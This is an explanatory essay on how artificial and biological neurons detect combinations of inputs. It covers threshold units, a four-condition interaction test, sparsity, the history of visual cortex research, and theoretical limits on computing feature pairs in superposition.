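# Neurons that detect combinations of inputs: theory, experiments and evidence from trained vision networks

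## What it means for a neuron to detect a combination

An artificial neural network is a program made of many small arithmetic steps of the same form, called units or neurons. The units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its input from earlier ones. Training adjusts the numbers inside the units until the network does a task well, such as naming what a photograph shows. Nobody decides in advance what any one unit should respond to, but researchers who examine trained image classifiers find units whose output rises for something a person can name, like an edge at a certain slant or a patch of fur. Some units respond to several such things in combination, for example short edges that line up into a curve, or wheels below windows. A conjunction detector is a unit that responds to a combination but little or not at all to its parts alone.

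It is hard to tell from ordinary photographs whether a unit detects a combination. Photographs of cars usually contain both wheels and windows, so a unit that fires for cars might fire only when both are present, when either is present, or more strongly as more of the car is visible. All three kinds of unit would respond similarly to these photographs, so telling them apart requires definitions and a way of measuring.

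### From pixels to a unit's output

A unit takes in a list of numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias, b), and replaces a negative total with zero:

f(x) = ReLU(w·x + b) = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

That last step is called ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, and the total before it is called the pre-activation. Inputs with positive weights excite the unit, and inputs with negative weights inhibit it. The unit fires when its output is above zero. A negative bias acts as a threshold, because the weighted sum must exceed the bias's magnitude before the unit fires. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an introductory essay on reading a network's weights by hand, describes the units in its main example as linear combinations of the previous layer followed by ReLU.

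Suppose a unit reads a three-by-three patch of a grey image in which every pixel is 0 (dark) or 1 (bright). Its weights are +1 for the three pixels in the middle column and −0.5 for the six on either side, and its bias is zero. Its output is 3 for a bright vertical line down the middle and 1 for a single bright pixel in the centre. A horizontal line through the centre gives 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and a fully bright patch also gives 0 because the six side pixels cancel the middle three. If only the bias changes, to −2, the vertical line gives 1, and one or two bright pixels of that line give 0. The unit used to respond most strongly to the vertical line but also to parts of it, and now it responds only when all three pixels of the line are bright.

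A convolutional network applies the same unit, with the same weights, at every position in the image. For the unit that detects vertical lines, the outputs form a map of where those lines are. A layer holds many such units, and each unit in the next layer reads a small patch of all their maps at once. It has a small grid of weights for each map, with one weight for each position in the patch. The network can therefore respond more strongly to wheels *below* windows than to a jumble of wheels and windows. A unit's receptive field is the part of the original image that can affect its output. This is three by three pixels for the line unit, and five by five for a unit in the next layer that reads a three-by-three patch of the line unit's map.

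### All of the parts, some of them, or any

In logic, the two extremes are a conjunction, A AND B, which holds only when all of its parts are present, and a union, A OR B, which holds when any one of them is. The condition "at least k of n" lies between them, becoming a conjunction when k equals n and a union when k is 1. The line unit with a bias of −2 computes a conjunction of its three middle pixels, provided that the sides are dark. Raising the bias to −1 would change the condition to "at least two of three".

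For two inputs that are either 0 or 1, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is an exact AND. In trained networks, inputs are seldom exactly 0 or 1. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained small networks on logical formulas and found strong evidence of what they call soft Boolean logic, in which the inputs are real numbers and the amount subtracted is a real number suited to those inputs. In a soft AND, an unusually large x₁ may exceed the threshold even when x₂ is 0.

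Two other kinds of unit can be mistaken for a conjunction detector. One responds more strongly as more of its template is present. For example, the line unit with zero bias outputs 1, 2 or 3 when one, two or three pixels in the middle column are bright. Because the complete line produces the largest output, anyone looking for the image that excites the unit most might wrongly conclude that it needs the complete line.

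The other kind of unit fires for any of several causes. Olah and colleagues describe a network that detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads along separate pathways, with later units that respond to either, which they call "unioning over cases". Excitation adds up in such units too, so an image containing several causes may excite the unit more than an image containing only one. The image they optimized to excite a unit for dog heads in any pose has a geometry no real dog could have. A picture containing both A and B therefore can't, by itself, show whether a unit needs both, responds more strongly to both, or responds just as well to either.

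### A test with four conditions

The remedy is to take the parts away. Prepare four stimuli that differ only in whether they contain A and B, record the unit's output for each, and compute

I = f(AB) − f(A) − f(B) + f(neither)

The difference f(A) − f(neither) is what A adds on its own, and f(AB) − f(B) is what A adds when B is already there. I is the second difference minus the first, which statisticians call the interaction in a two-by-two experiment. When I is zero, A and B together add exactly the sum of what each adds alone, and when I is positive, they add more.

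Here are the results for five artificial cases in which A and B are each 0 or 1:

| Unit | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict conjunction: ReLU(A + B − 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Graded template: ReLU(A + B) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Either part is enough: ReLU(3A + 3B − 1) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 | +1 |
| Fires only when both are missing: ReLU(1 − A − B) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
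| Pure union: max(A, B) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

A positive I does not prove that a unit is a strict conjunction. The strict conjunction scores +1, but so do a unit that fires strongly for A alone and a unit that both parts silence. In the unit for which either part is enough, the positive score comes from the threshold, which subtracts 1 from the response to A alone and 1 from the response to B alone, but only 1 from the response to both together. If A and B are direct inputs and both excite the unit, I is positive exactly when the pre-activation is below zero with neither part present and above zero with both. Almost any selective unit meets that condition, so a positive I then shows only that the unit crosses its threshold somewhere between having neither part and having both.

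We have to judge whether a neuron detects a combination from the four responses themselves. For a strict conjunction, f(AB) must be above zero and the other three must be zero. For a conjunction detector in the looser sense, f(A) and f(B) should be close to f(neither) and far below f(AB). It helps to report the larger of f(A) and f(B) as a share of f(AB). In the table, that share is 0% for the strict conjunction, 40% for the unit that either part excites and 50% for the graded template.

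The choice of background also affects the result. For example, ReLU(A + B + C − 1) fires when at least two of its three parts are present. With C absent, a test of A and B gives the same four outputs as a strict conjunction. With C present, A alone makes the unit fire and I drops to zero. When a pattern has more than two parts, it is safer to start from the complete pattern and remove each part separately. If every removal stops the unit from firing, it needs all the parts; otherwise, it needs only some.

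An experimenter who removes a part from a photograph has to fill the gap with something, and the fill may itself affect the unit. A grey square in place of a wheel, for example, has its own edges, which may inhibit the unit so that it stops responding even if it doesn't need a wheel. The result also depends on whether the experimenter records the pre-activation or the output of the ReLU. For direct inputs, the pre-activation is a plain sum, so its I is always zero and any interaction arises in the ReLU. For parts of an image that reach the unit through several earlier layers, even the pre-activation may show an interaction.

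### Rare firing, mixed units and optimized images

A unit that needs several things at once will tend to fire rarely, so discussions of conjunction detectors often turn to activation sparsity. This term can mean that one unit fires for few inputs, or that few units in a layer fire for one input. Suppose that a layer has 100 units and that each fires for ten of 1,000 images. Each unit is sparse, with a firing rate of 1%. If the ten images differ from unit to unit, a typical image activates about one unit. If all the units fire for the same ten images, those images activate the entire layer and the other 990 activate nothing. In both cases the average is 1%, whether taken across units or across images, but the two layers represent images very differently. Rare firing also does not show that a unit detects a conjunction, because a unit that detects a single uncommon thing fires rarely too.

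Researchers call a unit polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They argue that these have no subtle common theme, because images optimized for the unit contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate items. The dog-head unit is different because everything it detects is a view of one kind of object.

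Polysemantic units may be a by-product of superposition, in which a network represents more features in a layer than the layer has units. It does this by giving the features overlapping directions, where a direction is a pattern of activity across the units. A layer of n units can have only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can have grows exponentially with n. If a feature's direction involves several units, testing one unit at a time can miss it.

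Feature visualization is the usual way to get a first idea of what a unit responds to. A program adjusts the pixels of an image step by step so that the chosen unit fires more strongly, and a person looks at the result. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) likens the technique to recording from single cells in a brain. The method gives causal evidence, since everything in the picture is there because it raised the unit's output. But it provides only something like f(AB), the response to A and B together, and not the other three conditions.

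### Threshold units, cat cortex and cardinal cells

In 1894 the physiologist Sigmund Exner proposed that the visual system contains cells that detect the direction of movement. In his scheme, which Mollon (1977) recounts in *Neural Analysis*, signals from a row of points on the retina travel to one cell along paths of different lengths, so that movement in one direction makes them arrive together. The cell responds best only when they do, and Mollon calls it an AND-gate. Later recordings from the rabbit's retina showed that inhibition also plays a part, because a spot moving in the wrong direction could evoke less response than a stationary one, which excitation alone cannot explain. A cell can thus be selective for a combination through excitation by the right inputs or inhibition by the wrong ones.

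*A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943) modeled the neuron as a logical element that either fires or does not. The neuron fires when at least k of its n excitatory synapses are active within a short period and no inhibitory synapse is active. The threshold k and the wiring together determine whether firing represents a conjunction or a disjunction (called a union here). McCulloch and Pitts also proved that a network of these neurons without loops cannot compute a condition that holds when all of its inputs are silent. ReLU units can, because their bias may be positive, as in the unit that fires only when both parts are missing.

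In *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1959) recorded from real cells in the first visual area of the cortex in anaesthetized cats while shining small shapes of light into the eye. One cell responded weakly to a small round spot in the centre of its receptive field and strongly to a narrow vertical slit. A horizontal slit had no effect, and neither did a large spot that covered the whole field. The three-by-three line unit with zero bias gives the same four results for the same reason, because inputs along a central strip add up and inputs on either side cancel them. Since the small spot evoked some response while covering only part of the slit's area, the cell is better described as a graded template than as a strict conjunction.

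*Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1962) proposed how such cells might be wired. A "simple" cell, which responds to a slit or edge at a fixed place, would sum the signals of many cells from an earlier stage whose receptive fields lie in a row. A "complex" cell, which responds to an edge of the right orientation anywhere in a wider area, would take its input from many simple cells of that orientation, any of which could excite it. The scheme is therefore a combination followed by a union, and Hubel and Wiesel remarked that the complex cell is in a sense less selective than the cells that feed it. They called both proposals tentative, and by 1977 Mollon could cite complex cells that responded sooner than any simple cell in the same sample, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that simple cells are their only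 source of input.

Horace Barlow made the strongest claim for single cells in 1972, when he proposed that the activity of individual cells, which he called cardinal cells, represents meaningful events in the world, and that each such cell is active only rarely. His proposal links selectivity for a combination with sparsity, and the literature on artificial networks still pairs the two. Mollon's objection, which also persists, is that an experimenter can never know that the set of effective stimuli is complete, because an untried stimulus might excite the cell just as much. One cell in a macaque's temporal cortex responded best to a cut-out silhouette of a monkey's hand. Mollon pointed out that the silhouette closely resembles the striped gratings that strongly excite cells in quite different, primary visual areas.

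### The network behind most of the examples

An artificial network removes some of these obstacles. An experimenter can present any number of images, read every weight and record every unit without an electrode. Most of the manual studies of conjunction detectors in vision concern one network, InceptionV1, a convolutional image classifier from 2014. Its training images come from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labeled by category. About a hundred of the categories are kinds of dog, and Olah and colleagues accordingly found many units for fur, snouts and dog heads.

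The layers closest to the image are conv2d0, conv2d1 and conv2d2, followed by mixed3a, mixed3b and the later mixed layers. Researchers identify a unit by its layer and number, so 4e:55, which detects cat faces and car fronts, is unit 55 in mixed4e. Units in the early layers detect edges, curves and simple textures, while a unit that detects cars is in mixed4c, fairly late in the network.

Many of the network's units sit in branches that first compress the previous layer into a few channels and then apply a three-by-three or five-by-five convolution. Olah and colleagues multiply the weights of the two steps and read the product as one set of weights. As they acknowledge, this leaves out a ReLU between the steps. They also report curve detectors in three other classifiers, AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, but describe their evidence that the same features form across networks as anecdotal.

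## How a threshold makes one unit selective and sparse

When its inputs are either 0 (off) or 1 (on), the unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) computes their conjunction. It fires only when both inputs are on, because the bias of −1 cancels a single input. Without the bias, the unit fires when at least one input is on.

### From any input to all of them

With n inputs and a weight of 1 on each, the weighted sum is the number of inputs that are on. If the bias is −t, the unit fires when more than t inputs are on, so t is the unit's threshold. For three inputs, changing t has these effects:

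| Threshold t | The unit fires when | Output for one, two and three inputs on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any input is on | 1, 2, 3 |
| 1 | at least two are on | 0, 1, 2 |
| 2 | all three are on | 0, 0, 1 |
| 3 | never | 0, 0, 0 |

In general, a unit with a threshold of k − 1 responds when at least k of its n inputs are active. The weights are the same in every row, so changing the bias alone turns the unit from a union into a conjunction. A network learns this bias in training.

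A threshold of exactly 2 leaves no room for error, because the unit fires weakly if two inputs are at 1 and the third is at 0.01 instead of 0. With a threshold of 2.5, each input can be wrong by up to one sixth before the unit might fire for two inputs or fail to fire for three. For a conjunction of n inputs, even the best threshold tolerates an error of only 1/(2n) in each input, or one twentieth for ten inputs, so strict conjunctions of many inputs are fragile.

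Unequal weights can make one input necessary while leaving a choice among the others. With weights of 2, 1 and 1 and a threshold of 2, the unit fires only when the first input is on together with at least one of the others, for example a wheel plus either a window or a headlamp. The wheel is necessary because the other two weights add up to only 2, which does not exceed the threshold. In any unit with binary inputs and positive weights, an input is necessary if all the other weights together do not exceed the threshold. If that holds for every input, the unit needs all of them.

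### How often the unit fires

Suppose each of three inputs is on for 10% of images, independently of the others. All three are off in 0.9³ = 72.9% of images, so a unit with threshold 0 fires on the remaining 27.1%. With threshold 1 it fires on 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of images, and with threshold 2 on 0.1³ = 0.1%. Raising the threshold makes the unit much sparser, but it detects nothing of interest here, because independent inputs are all on together only by chance.

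The three inputs may also share a common cause, such as a curve that is present in 2% of images and always switches on all three. The inputs might be detectors for three short edges along the curve. If each input is still on in 10% of images overall, it must be on in 8.16% of the images without a curve. If the inputs are independent of each other in those images, all three are on in 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0816³ = 2.05% of all images, about 20 times as often as before.

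| Threshold | Firing rate, independent inputs | Firing rate, with curves | Share of firings in which a curve is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.1% | 24.1% | 8% |
| 1 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 52% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 2.05% | 97% |

When one given input is on, the probability of a curve is 0.02/0.10, or 20%. When all three are on, it is 97%. The unit with threshold 0 is a less reliable sign of a curve than any single input, because it fires whenever any of the three comes on without a curve. The unit with threshold 2 fires only when all three are on, so its firing is much stronger evidence of a curve than any single input. It fires rarely because curves are rare.

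This example favours the unit that needs all three inputs, because it assumes that every curve switches on all of them. If each edge detector independently misses one curve in ten and still fires on 10% of images overall, that unit detects only 73% of the curves, though 96% of its firings are still correct. A unit that needs at least two inputs detects 97% of the curves, but only half of its firings are correct. Which is better depends on whether missed curves or false alarms do more harm to later layers.

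### Suspicious coincidences

Barlow's name for events that occur together more often than their separate frequencies predict was "suspicious coincidences". Edelman, Hiles and colleagues, in *Probabilistic principles in unsupervised learning of visual structure*, express his criterion as a ratio:

r = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

The ratio is 1 if A and B are independent. In the curve example, it is about 2.7 for any two of the inputs, and the corresponding ratio for all three is about 20. By Barlow's criterion, a high ratio is a reason to represent the combination as a separate feature.

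The parts may still need units of their own. Edelman and colleagues distinguish the ratio from mutual predictability, which is the smaller of P(A given B) and P(B given A). If two parts always occur together, one symbol can stand for both, but if they often occur apart, they may be worth representing separately. In the curve example, when one input is on, a particular other input is on only 27% of the time, so a network would benefit from adding a curve detector and keeping the edge detectors.

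To find out which statistic affects human learning, Edelman and colleagues showed Chinese characters to people who could not read them, and timed how quickly they could tell whether a pair of characters was part of a group of three. In an experiment with 14 people that held r constant, exposure sped up recognition far more for pairs whose characters always appeared together than for pairs whose characters sometimes appeared apart. When a second experiment, with 81 people, varied both measures, both had an effect, but they interacted in a complicated way that the researchers did not explain. So Barlow's ratio is only part of what makes people treat two shapes as one.

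Barlow (2001), in *Redundancy reduction revisited*, calls unequal joint probabilities "hidden" redundancy because the frequencies of the separate elements do not reveal them. If the elements of a code are independent, multiplying the frequencies of a combination's parts gives the frequency of the combination. Otherwise, Barlow explains, a unit that fires only for the combination makes its frequency easy to count.

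Barlow also argues that a rarely active unit conveys more when it fires. In information theory, an event with probability p conveys −log₂ p bits, so the strict curve unit conveys 5.6 bits when it fires and one of its inputs conveys 3.3. But the unit's silence conveys almost nothing. Averaged over all images, the unit provides only 0.14 bits, against 0.47 for one input, so a network needs many such units to describe an image.

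A unit's weights, rather than its threshold, determine which coincidence it detects. *Sleep-Dependent Synaptic Down-Selection (II)* (Hashmi, Nere and Tononi, 2013) simulated a neuron with six external inputs, each active 10% of the time. If the inputs were independent, any two would coincide 1% of the time, but two of them, A and B, coincided 9% of the time. A neuron with equal weights fired more often for A and B together than for other pairs, but only because that pair was more common. A neuron with larger weights on A and B was selective for the pair.

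With the same inputs, the selectivity of a ReLU unit with threshold 1 depends heavily on its weights. If all six weights are 1, the unit fires 14% of the time, and A and B are both on in 63% of those cases. If the weights on A and B stay at 1 and the other four are 0, it fires 9% of the time, and only when A and B are both on.

### One strong input can be enough

If x₁ and x₂ can take any value and are plotted as the axes of a graph, the unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) fires everywhere on one side of the line x₁ + x₂ = 1. With more inputs, the line becomes a flat surface, and the region where the unit fires is called a half-space. When a model of a biological neuron applies a nonlinearity to a weighted sum, all inputs with the same sum produce the same response, whatever the nonlinearity. Pitkow and Meister stress this limit in *Neural Computation in Sensory Systems*.

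The inputs (1, 1) and (2, 0) therefore both give an output of 1, and (5, 0) gives 4. One strong part alone can excite the unit more than both parts together at ordinary strength. The soft ANDs that Adler and colleagues found in trained networks have this weakness. Raising the threshold does not remove it if the inputs have no upper limit, because any x₁ above the threshold activates the unit on its own.

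If no input can exceed a maximum M, a threshold of (n − 1)M restores the strict conjunction. With one input at zero, the other n − 1 add up to at most (n − 1)M, which only equals the threshold. But the unit now also fails to fire for many complete combinations, such as a faint curve with all its parts present. If all n inputs have the same strength, the unit fires only when that strength is above (1 − 1/n)M. This cutoff is half the maximum for two inputs, two thirds for three and 90% for ten.

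Pixels have a limited range, so every unit in an image classifier has a maximum possible output. That maximum may be far higher than any output the unit produces for ordinary photographs, and a threshold based on it would make the next unit useless. A practical threshold has to be lower, so some unusually strong parts can exceed it on their own.

### Inhibition from rival features

Inhibition can exclude some of these cases because it grows with the strength of the image, whereas a bias stays fixed. Let x₁ and x₂ detect two neighbouring pieces of a curve, and let y detect a straight continuation of the first piece. The unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − y) has no bias. A straight line of strength s gives x₁ = y = s and x₂ = 0, so the unit is silent for any s. A curve of strength s gives x₁ = x₂ = s and y = 0, so the output is 2s. Without y, the unit would need a threshold of at least s to stay silent for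 the straight line, and it would then also be silent for every curve of strength s/2 or less.

Inhibition also removes false alarms from patterns that contain all the right parts plus others. For example, a grid of crossing lines may switch on all three edge inputs of the strict curve unit and a fourth input for edges in the crossing direction. If grids appear in 1% of images and curves in 2%, grids cause about a third of the unit's firings. A weight of −1 on the fourth input brings the total for a grid down to 3 − 1 − 2 = 0. The unit then also misses curves with another edge running across them.

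This remedy depends on the rival input, y, being active whenever the unit should be silent. A piece of edge with nothing on either side makes x₁ large and leaves y at zero, so the unit fires for one part alone. Subtracting a direct input changes the angle of the half-space's boundary, but the boundary stays flat.

Inhibition from a unit that has its own threshold can bend the boundary of a neuron's response region. Pitkow and Meister describe cells in the visual cortex whose response to a short line changes when a second line, which evokes no response by itself, appears outside the receptive field. The change depends on whether the two lines are aligned. Pitkow and Meister suggest that such influences help give neurons curved response regions. Units in the same layer can also inhibit one another. Földiák (1990), in *Forming sparse representations by local anti-Hebbian learning*, showed that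 a layer that learns these inhibitory connections can develop a sparse code whose elements depend less on each other.

### Conditions that one unit cannot compute

XOR, short for "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. A single unit with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold t cannot compute it. The unit needs a threshold of at least 0 to stay silent when both inputs are off, and it needs w₁ > t and w₂ > t to fire for each input alone. Adding these last two inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t ≥ t, since t is not negative. The unit therefore also fires when both inputs are on, even though XOR is false in that case.

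A second unit solves the problem. Let h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), the conjunction detector from the start of this section. Then ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2h) gives 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise, because the inhibitory term −2h cancels x₁ + x₂ when both inputs are on.

A single unit also cannot compute some conditions that don't require any input to be absent. Suppose four binary inputs represent a left wheel, a right wheel, a left window and a right window, and the unit should fire only when both a wheel and a window are present. It must fire for the left wheel with the left window and for the right wheel with the right window, so the four weights together must exceed 2t. It must stay silent for two wheels without a window and for two windows without a wheel, so the four weights together must be at most 2t. No set of weights can do both, so a unit that fires for every pair of a wheel and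 a window also fires for two wheels alone or two windows alone.

The network needs an earlier stage whose output depends on whether any wheel is present, not on how many there are. Pitkow and Meister describe models of vision with such a stage, which takes the largest of several similar inputs instead of their sum. If W is the larger of the two wheel inputs and V is the larger of the two window inputs, ReLU(W + V − 1) gives the right answer in all sixteen cases.

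Adding more units can also handle inputs of unlimited strength. The expression x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) equals the smaller of x₁ and x₂. If the inputs are never negative, a unit that computes it fires exactly when both are above zero, so its output is zero when x₂ is zero, however strong x₁ is.

Pitkow and Meister show how to build a response region of any shape for two receptors. Each receptor feeds n neurons, and each neuron responds to a narrow range of that receptor's values. Combining neurons from the two receptors in pairs with AND gives n² neurons that each respond to one small patch of the graph, and OR then joins the desired patches. Ten ranges per receptor require 100 AND neurons, and each additional receptor multiplies that number by ten. Biological visual systems expand in this way to some extent. Pitkow and Meister estimate that the number of neurons increases about a hundredfold from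 the retina to the primary visual cortex, and activity becomes sparser along the way.

### Looking for a sparse pattern among many inputs

A unit with hundreds of inputs receives some excitation by chance nearly all the time. If 1,000 inputs with weights of 1 are each on 10% of the time, their sum averages 100, so a threshold of 100 would let the unit fire on nearly half of all images. *Computing with Neural Synchrony* gives a similar rule for biological neurons, which are sensitive to coincidences only if their average background input is below their threshold.

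Ahmad and Hawkins (2016), in *How do neurons operate on sparse distributed representations?*, calculated how often chance alone would set off a unit that looks for one particular pattern. Their model describes a short segment of a dendrite, one of the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs. There are n cells, of which a are active at any time. The segment has connections to s of them, all with the same weight, and it responds when at least θ of those s are active. For a random set of active cells, the probability of a false match is

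P = Σ C(s, b) × C(n − s, a − b) / C(n, a), summed over b from θ to s

where C(n, a) is the number of ways to choose a things out of n. The numerator counts the activity patterns in which exactly b active cells connect to the segment and the other a − b do not. The denominator counts all possible patterns.

Ahmad and Hawkins's main example has 10,000 cells, 300 of them active, and a segment with 30 connections to cells in the pattern it detects. By chance, an average of 0.9 of these connections would be active. With θ = 12, they put the probability of a false match at about 10⁻¹². Evaluating the formula gives about 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹ for at least 12 active connections and 9 × 10⁻¹³ for at least 13. Their figure therefore fits a segment that needs *more* than 12 active connections, as a ReLU unit with a bias of −12 would.

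Requiring only 12 of 30 connections to be active also makes the segment robust to missing inputs. If 60 of the 300 cells in the pattern are silent, the probability that the segment misses the pattern is below one in ten million. A strict conjunction of all 30 connections would miss it more than 99.9% of the time. When inputs are numerous and sparse, a unit can require well under half of its inputs and still be extremely selective. A large collection of such segments can be selective too. With θ = 15, a million segments that each detect a different random pattern have a combined false-match probability of about one in a billion.

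The advantage disappears when activity is dense. If half of the 10,000 cells are active, 15 of the 30 connections are active on average, and the segment with θ = 12 responds to about 90% of random patterns.

One segment can detect several patterns. In another example from Ahmad and Hawkins, a segment has 25 connections for each of ten patterns, in a population of 20,000 cells with 100 active. With θ = 15, it responds to any of the ten patterns and to fewer than one in 10¹¹ random patterns. It would also respond to a mixture, such as eight active connections from one pattern and seven from another. Random activity almost never produces such a mixture, so a low firing rate on random inputs cannot be used to tell whether the segment detects one pattern or ten.

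Ahmad and Hawkins checked the formula by generating 100 million random pairs of patterns for each setting, and the simulated and predicted rates were nearly identical. This confirms the arithmetic, but both the formula and the simulations assume that cells are active at random and independently. Ahmad and Hawkins acknowledge that correlations make false matches more likely, though they expect the method to tolerate a good deal of overlap.

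Inputs from images are usually correlated, since neighbouring points tend to have similar brightness and the parts of an object appear together. The false alarms that matter therefore come from patterns that resemble the one the segment detects. A pattern that shares half of its 300 active cells with that one will activate about 15 of the 30 connections, and will trigger the segment with θ = 12 about nine times in ten.

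## How a layer can compute more combinations than it has neurons

A unit such as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) detects a single pair of features. With one unit per pair, m features need m(m − 1)/2 units, or 499,500 for 1,000 features. One unit per triple would require about 166 million. But nearly all of these units would output zero at any moment. When an image contains three of the 1,000 features, for example, only three of the 499,500 pairs are present. One unit can therefore help detect many pairs, as long as the combined outputs of several units identify which pairs are present.

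*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) defines when a layer has computed a pair of features. Some fixed weighted sum of the layer's outputs, the pair's reading, must stay within a small error ε of 1 when both features are active and within ε of 0 otherwise. Units in the next layer can use this reading directly because they already compute weighted sums.

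### Sharing units at random

In Hänni and colleagues' construction, each unit connects to a random subset of the features. Each connection has a weight of 1 and each unit has a bias of −1, so a unit fires when at least two features in its subset are active. The readout for a pair of features is the average output of all the units connected to both.

For example, with 1,000 features and 10,000 units, if each unit's subset includes each feature with a probability of 10%, a subset contains about 100 features and any two features share about 100 units. If only features a, b and c are active, each unit that a and b share outputs 1, or 2 if its subset also contains c, so the reading for a and b is about 1.1. For a and an inactive feature e, each shared unit outputs 1 for each of b and c in its subset, so the reading is about 0.2. For two inactive features, the reading is about 0.03.

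The averaging is essential because any one of the units that a and e share has a 19% chance of firing, while the average over 100 of them is usually close to 0.2. The reading for a complete pair never falls below 1, so a cutoff just under 1 separates complete pairs from incomplete ones almost perfectly. With only 1,000 units, two features would share ten on average, and about 22 of the pairs would have no shared units to average.

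The construction saves units but not weights. With one unit per pair, each unit has two input weights, for a total of 999,000. The shared layer has about a million input weights, and reading every pair takes another 50 million, because each reading averages about 100 units.

The same method works for larger combinations if the bias changes. For triples the bias is −2, but three given features share only about ten of the 10,000 units, so each feature needs a larger subset of units.

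### How many units the proofs require

The main figure that Hänni and colleagues report for computing all pairs is of order m^(2/3) units, apart from constants and powers of log m. Without those factors, m^(2/3) is 100 for 1,000 features and 10,000 for a million. This figure covers the harder case in which the features are already in superposition when they reach the layer. Their individual theorems give different widths for different settings:

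| Setting | Order of the number of units, ignoring powers of log m |
|---|---|
| One layer, each feature has its own input | 1/ε² |
| One layer, features arrive in superposition | √m/ε² |
| Many layers, at most s features active in each | m^(2/3) × s² |

When the network has many layers, it computes m chosen conditions at each step, not all pairs. Small errors in the readings would grow from step to step, so Hänni and colleagues follow each layer that computes ANDs with one that shrinks the errors.

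These results all assume that features are binary and that few are active at once. In the example with 10,000 units, if 30 features are active instead of three, the readout is about 2.9 for a pair with one active feature and about 2 for a pair with none. Both values exceed the cutoff of 1, so the cutoff is useless. Hänni and colleagues say it is an open question whether a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse.

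The results are also asymptotic, meaning they describe how the number of units grows when m is very large. The proof for the easiest setting uses about log⁸ m/ε² units. With natural logarithms, log⁸ m is 5.2 million for 1,000 features, ten times the number of pairs. For a million features, it is 1.3 billion, compared with 500 billion pairs. The theorem therefore guarantees no saving for 1,000 features, although the example shows that one is already possible with a looser standard of accuracy.

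### Giving each pair its own code

If a network needs only some of the pairs, it can combine their features more directly. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) assign each required pair a small random set of units, called its code, and connect both features to exactly those units. Every unit in the code then computes the AND of the two features.

Adler and colleagues illustrate this with three pairs. Features x₃ and x₆ both connect to units 4 and 10 with a weight of 1, and each unit has a bias of −1, so both compute ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1). The codes for the other two pairs, x₂ with x₄ and x₇ with x₉, both include unit 2. If x₂ and x₇ are active but x₄ and x₉ are not, unit 2 outputs 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, even though neither pair is complete.

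The size of the error depends on the length of the codes. With two units per code, both incomplete pairs would read 0.5. If x₄ also became active, unit 2 would output 2, and the incomplete pair x₇ and x₉ would read 1, the same as a complete pair. With 20 units per code and only one in common, these false readings of 0.5 and 1 would fall to 0.05 and 0.1.

The random-subset construction gives each feature its own set of units and computes a pair wherever two sets overlap, which suits features that belong to many pairs. Codes for pairs work better for features that belong to few, because a feature in many pairs would activate many codes at once. Adler and Shavit's full algorithm therefore treats a feature differently once it appears in more than m′^(1/4) pairs, where m′ is the number of pairs to compute. If the network must compute all 499,500 pairs of 1,000 features, that limit is about 27,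 but every feature appears in 999 pairs, so none can use the simple codes.

Adler and Shavit remove the noise from overlapping codes in stages. The network averages the outputs over each code, which gives 1 for a complete pair and a small value for the others. It then encodes the results with a new set of random codes, and further biases and ReLUs turn the small values into zeros. The final output is exact, so such steps can follow one another without errors building up.

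The total is of order √m′ × log m′ units. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) links this efficiency to the thresholding after each stage. Ignoring logarithms and constants, 1,000 units could compute about a million pairs, compared with about 32,000 conditions per step in the deep networks of Hänni and colleagues. However, the number of units needed grows exponentially with the number of active features, increasing by a factor of order v × 2^v × log m for v active features.

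### A lower limit on the number of units

Adler and Shavit also proved that sharing cannot go much further. Suppose one network design must be able to compute any ordered list of m′ pairs, with only its weights changing from list to list. Different lists need different weights, so the weights must contain enough bits to distinguish every list. With 1,000 features, specifying one of the 499,500 pairs takes about 19 bits, and specifying a list of 1,000 pairs takes about 18,900. If the network has a single n × n matrix of weights with 8 bits each, n must be at least 49.

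In general, the weights need on the order of m′ log m′ bits. With square weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight, the network needs at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) units, so n units can compute at most on the order of n²/log n pairs. Storing features without computing anything new needs far fewer units, which can be as few as log m′.

The argument does not depend on the activation function or the wiring. A version of it covers networks that give wrong outputs for a fixed share of inputs, as long as that share is below one half. The limit is weaker if the order of the outputs doesn't matter.

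The random-subset layer can have fewer units than this limit when each feature has its own input. This is consistent with the limit because much of the information about the pairs is in the weights of the readings, which the count of units does not include. Adler and Shavit acknowledge that an earlier algorithm of this kind outperforms their bound because its inputs and outputs are not in superposition.

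### Interference when many gates read one vector

Even if every pair of features has its own unit, called a gate, the features may have to share a narrow layer. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculated how wide that layer must be in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*. In their model, each of m features has a random direction in a space of d dimensions, and the layer holds the sum of the directions of the k active features. A gate measures this sum along the directions of its two features, adds the two measurements and compares the total with a threshold. Without interference between features, the total would be 2 if both of the gate's features were active, 1 if only one was and 0 if neither was, so a natural threshold is 1.5.

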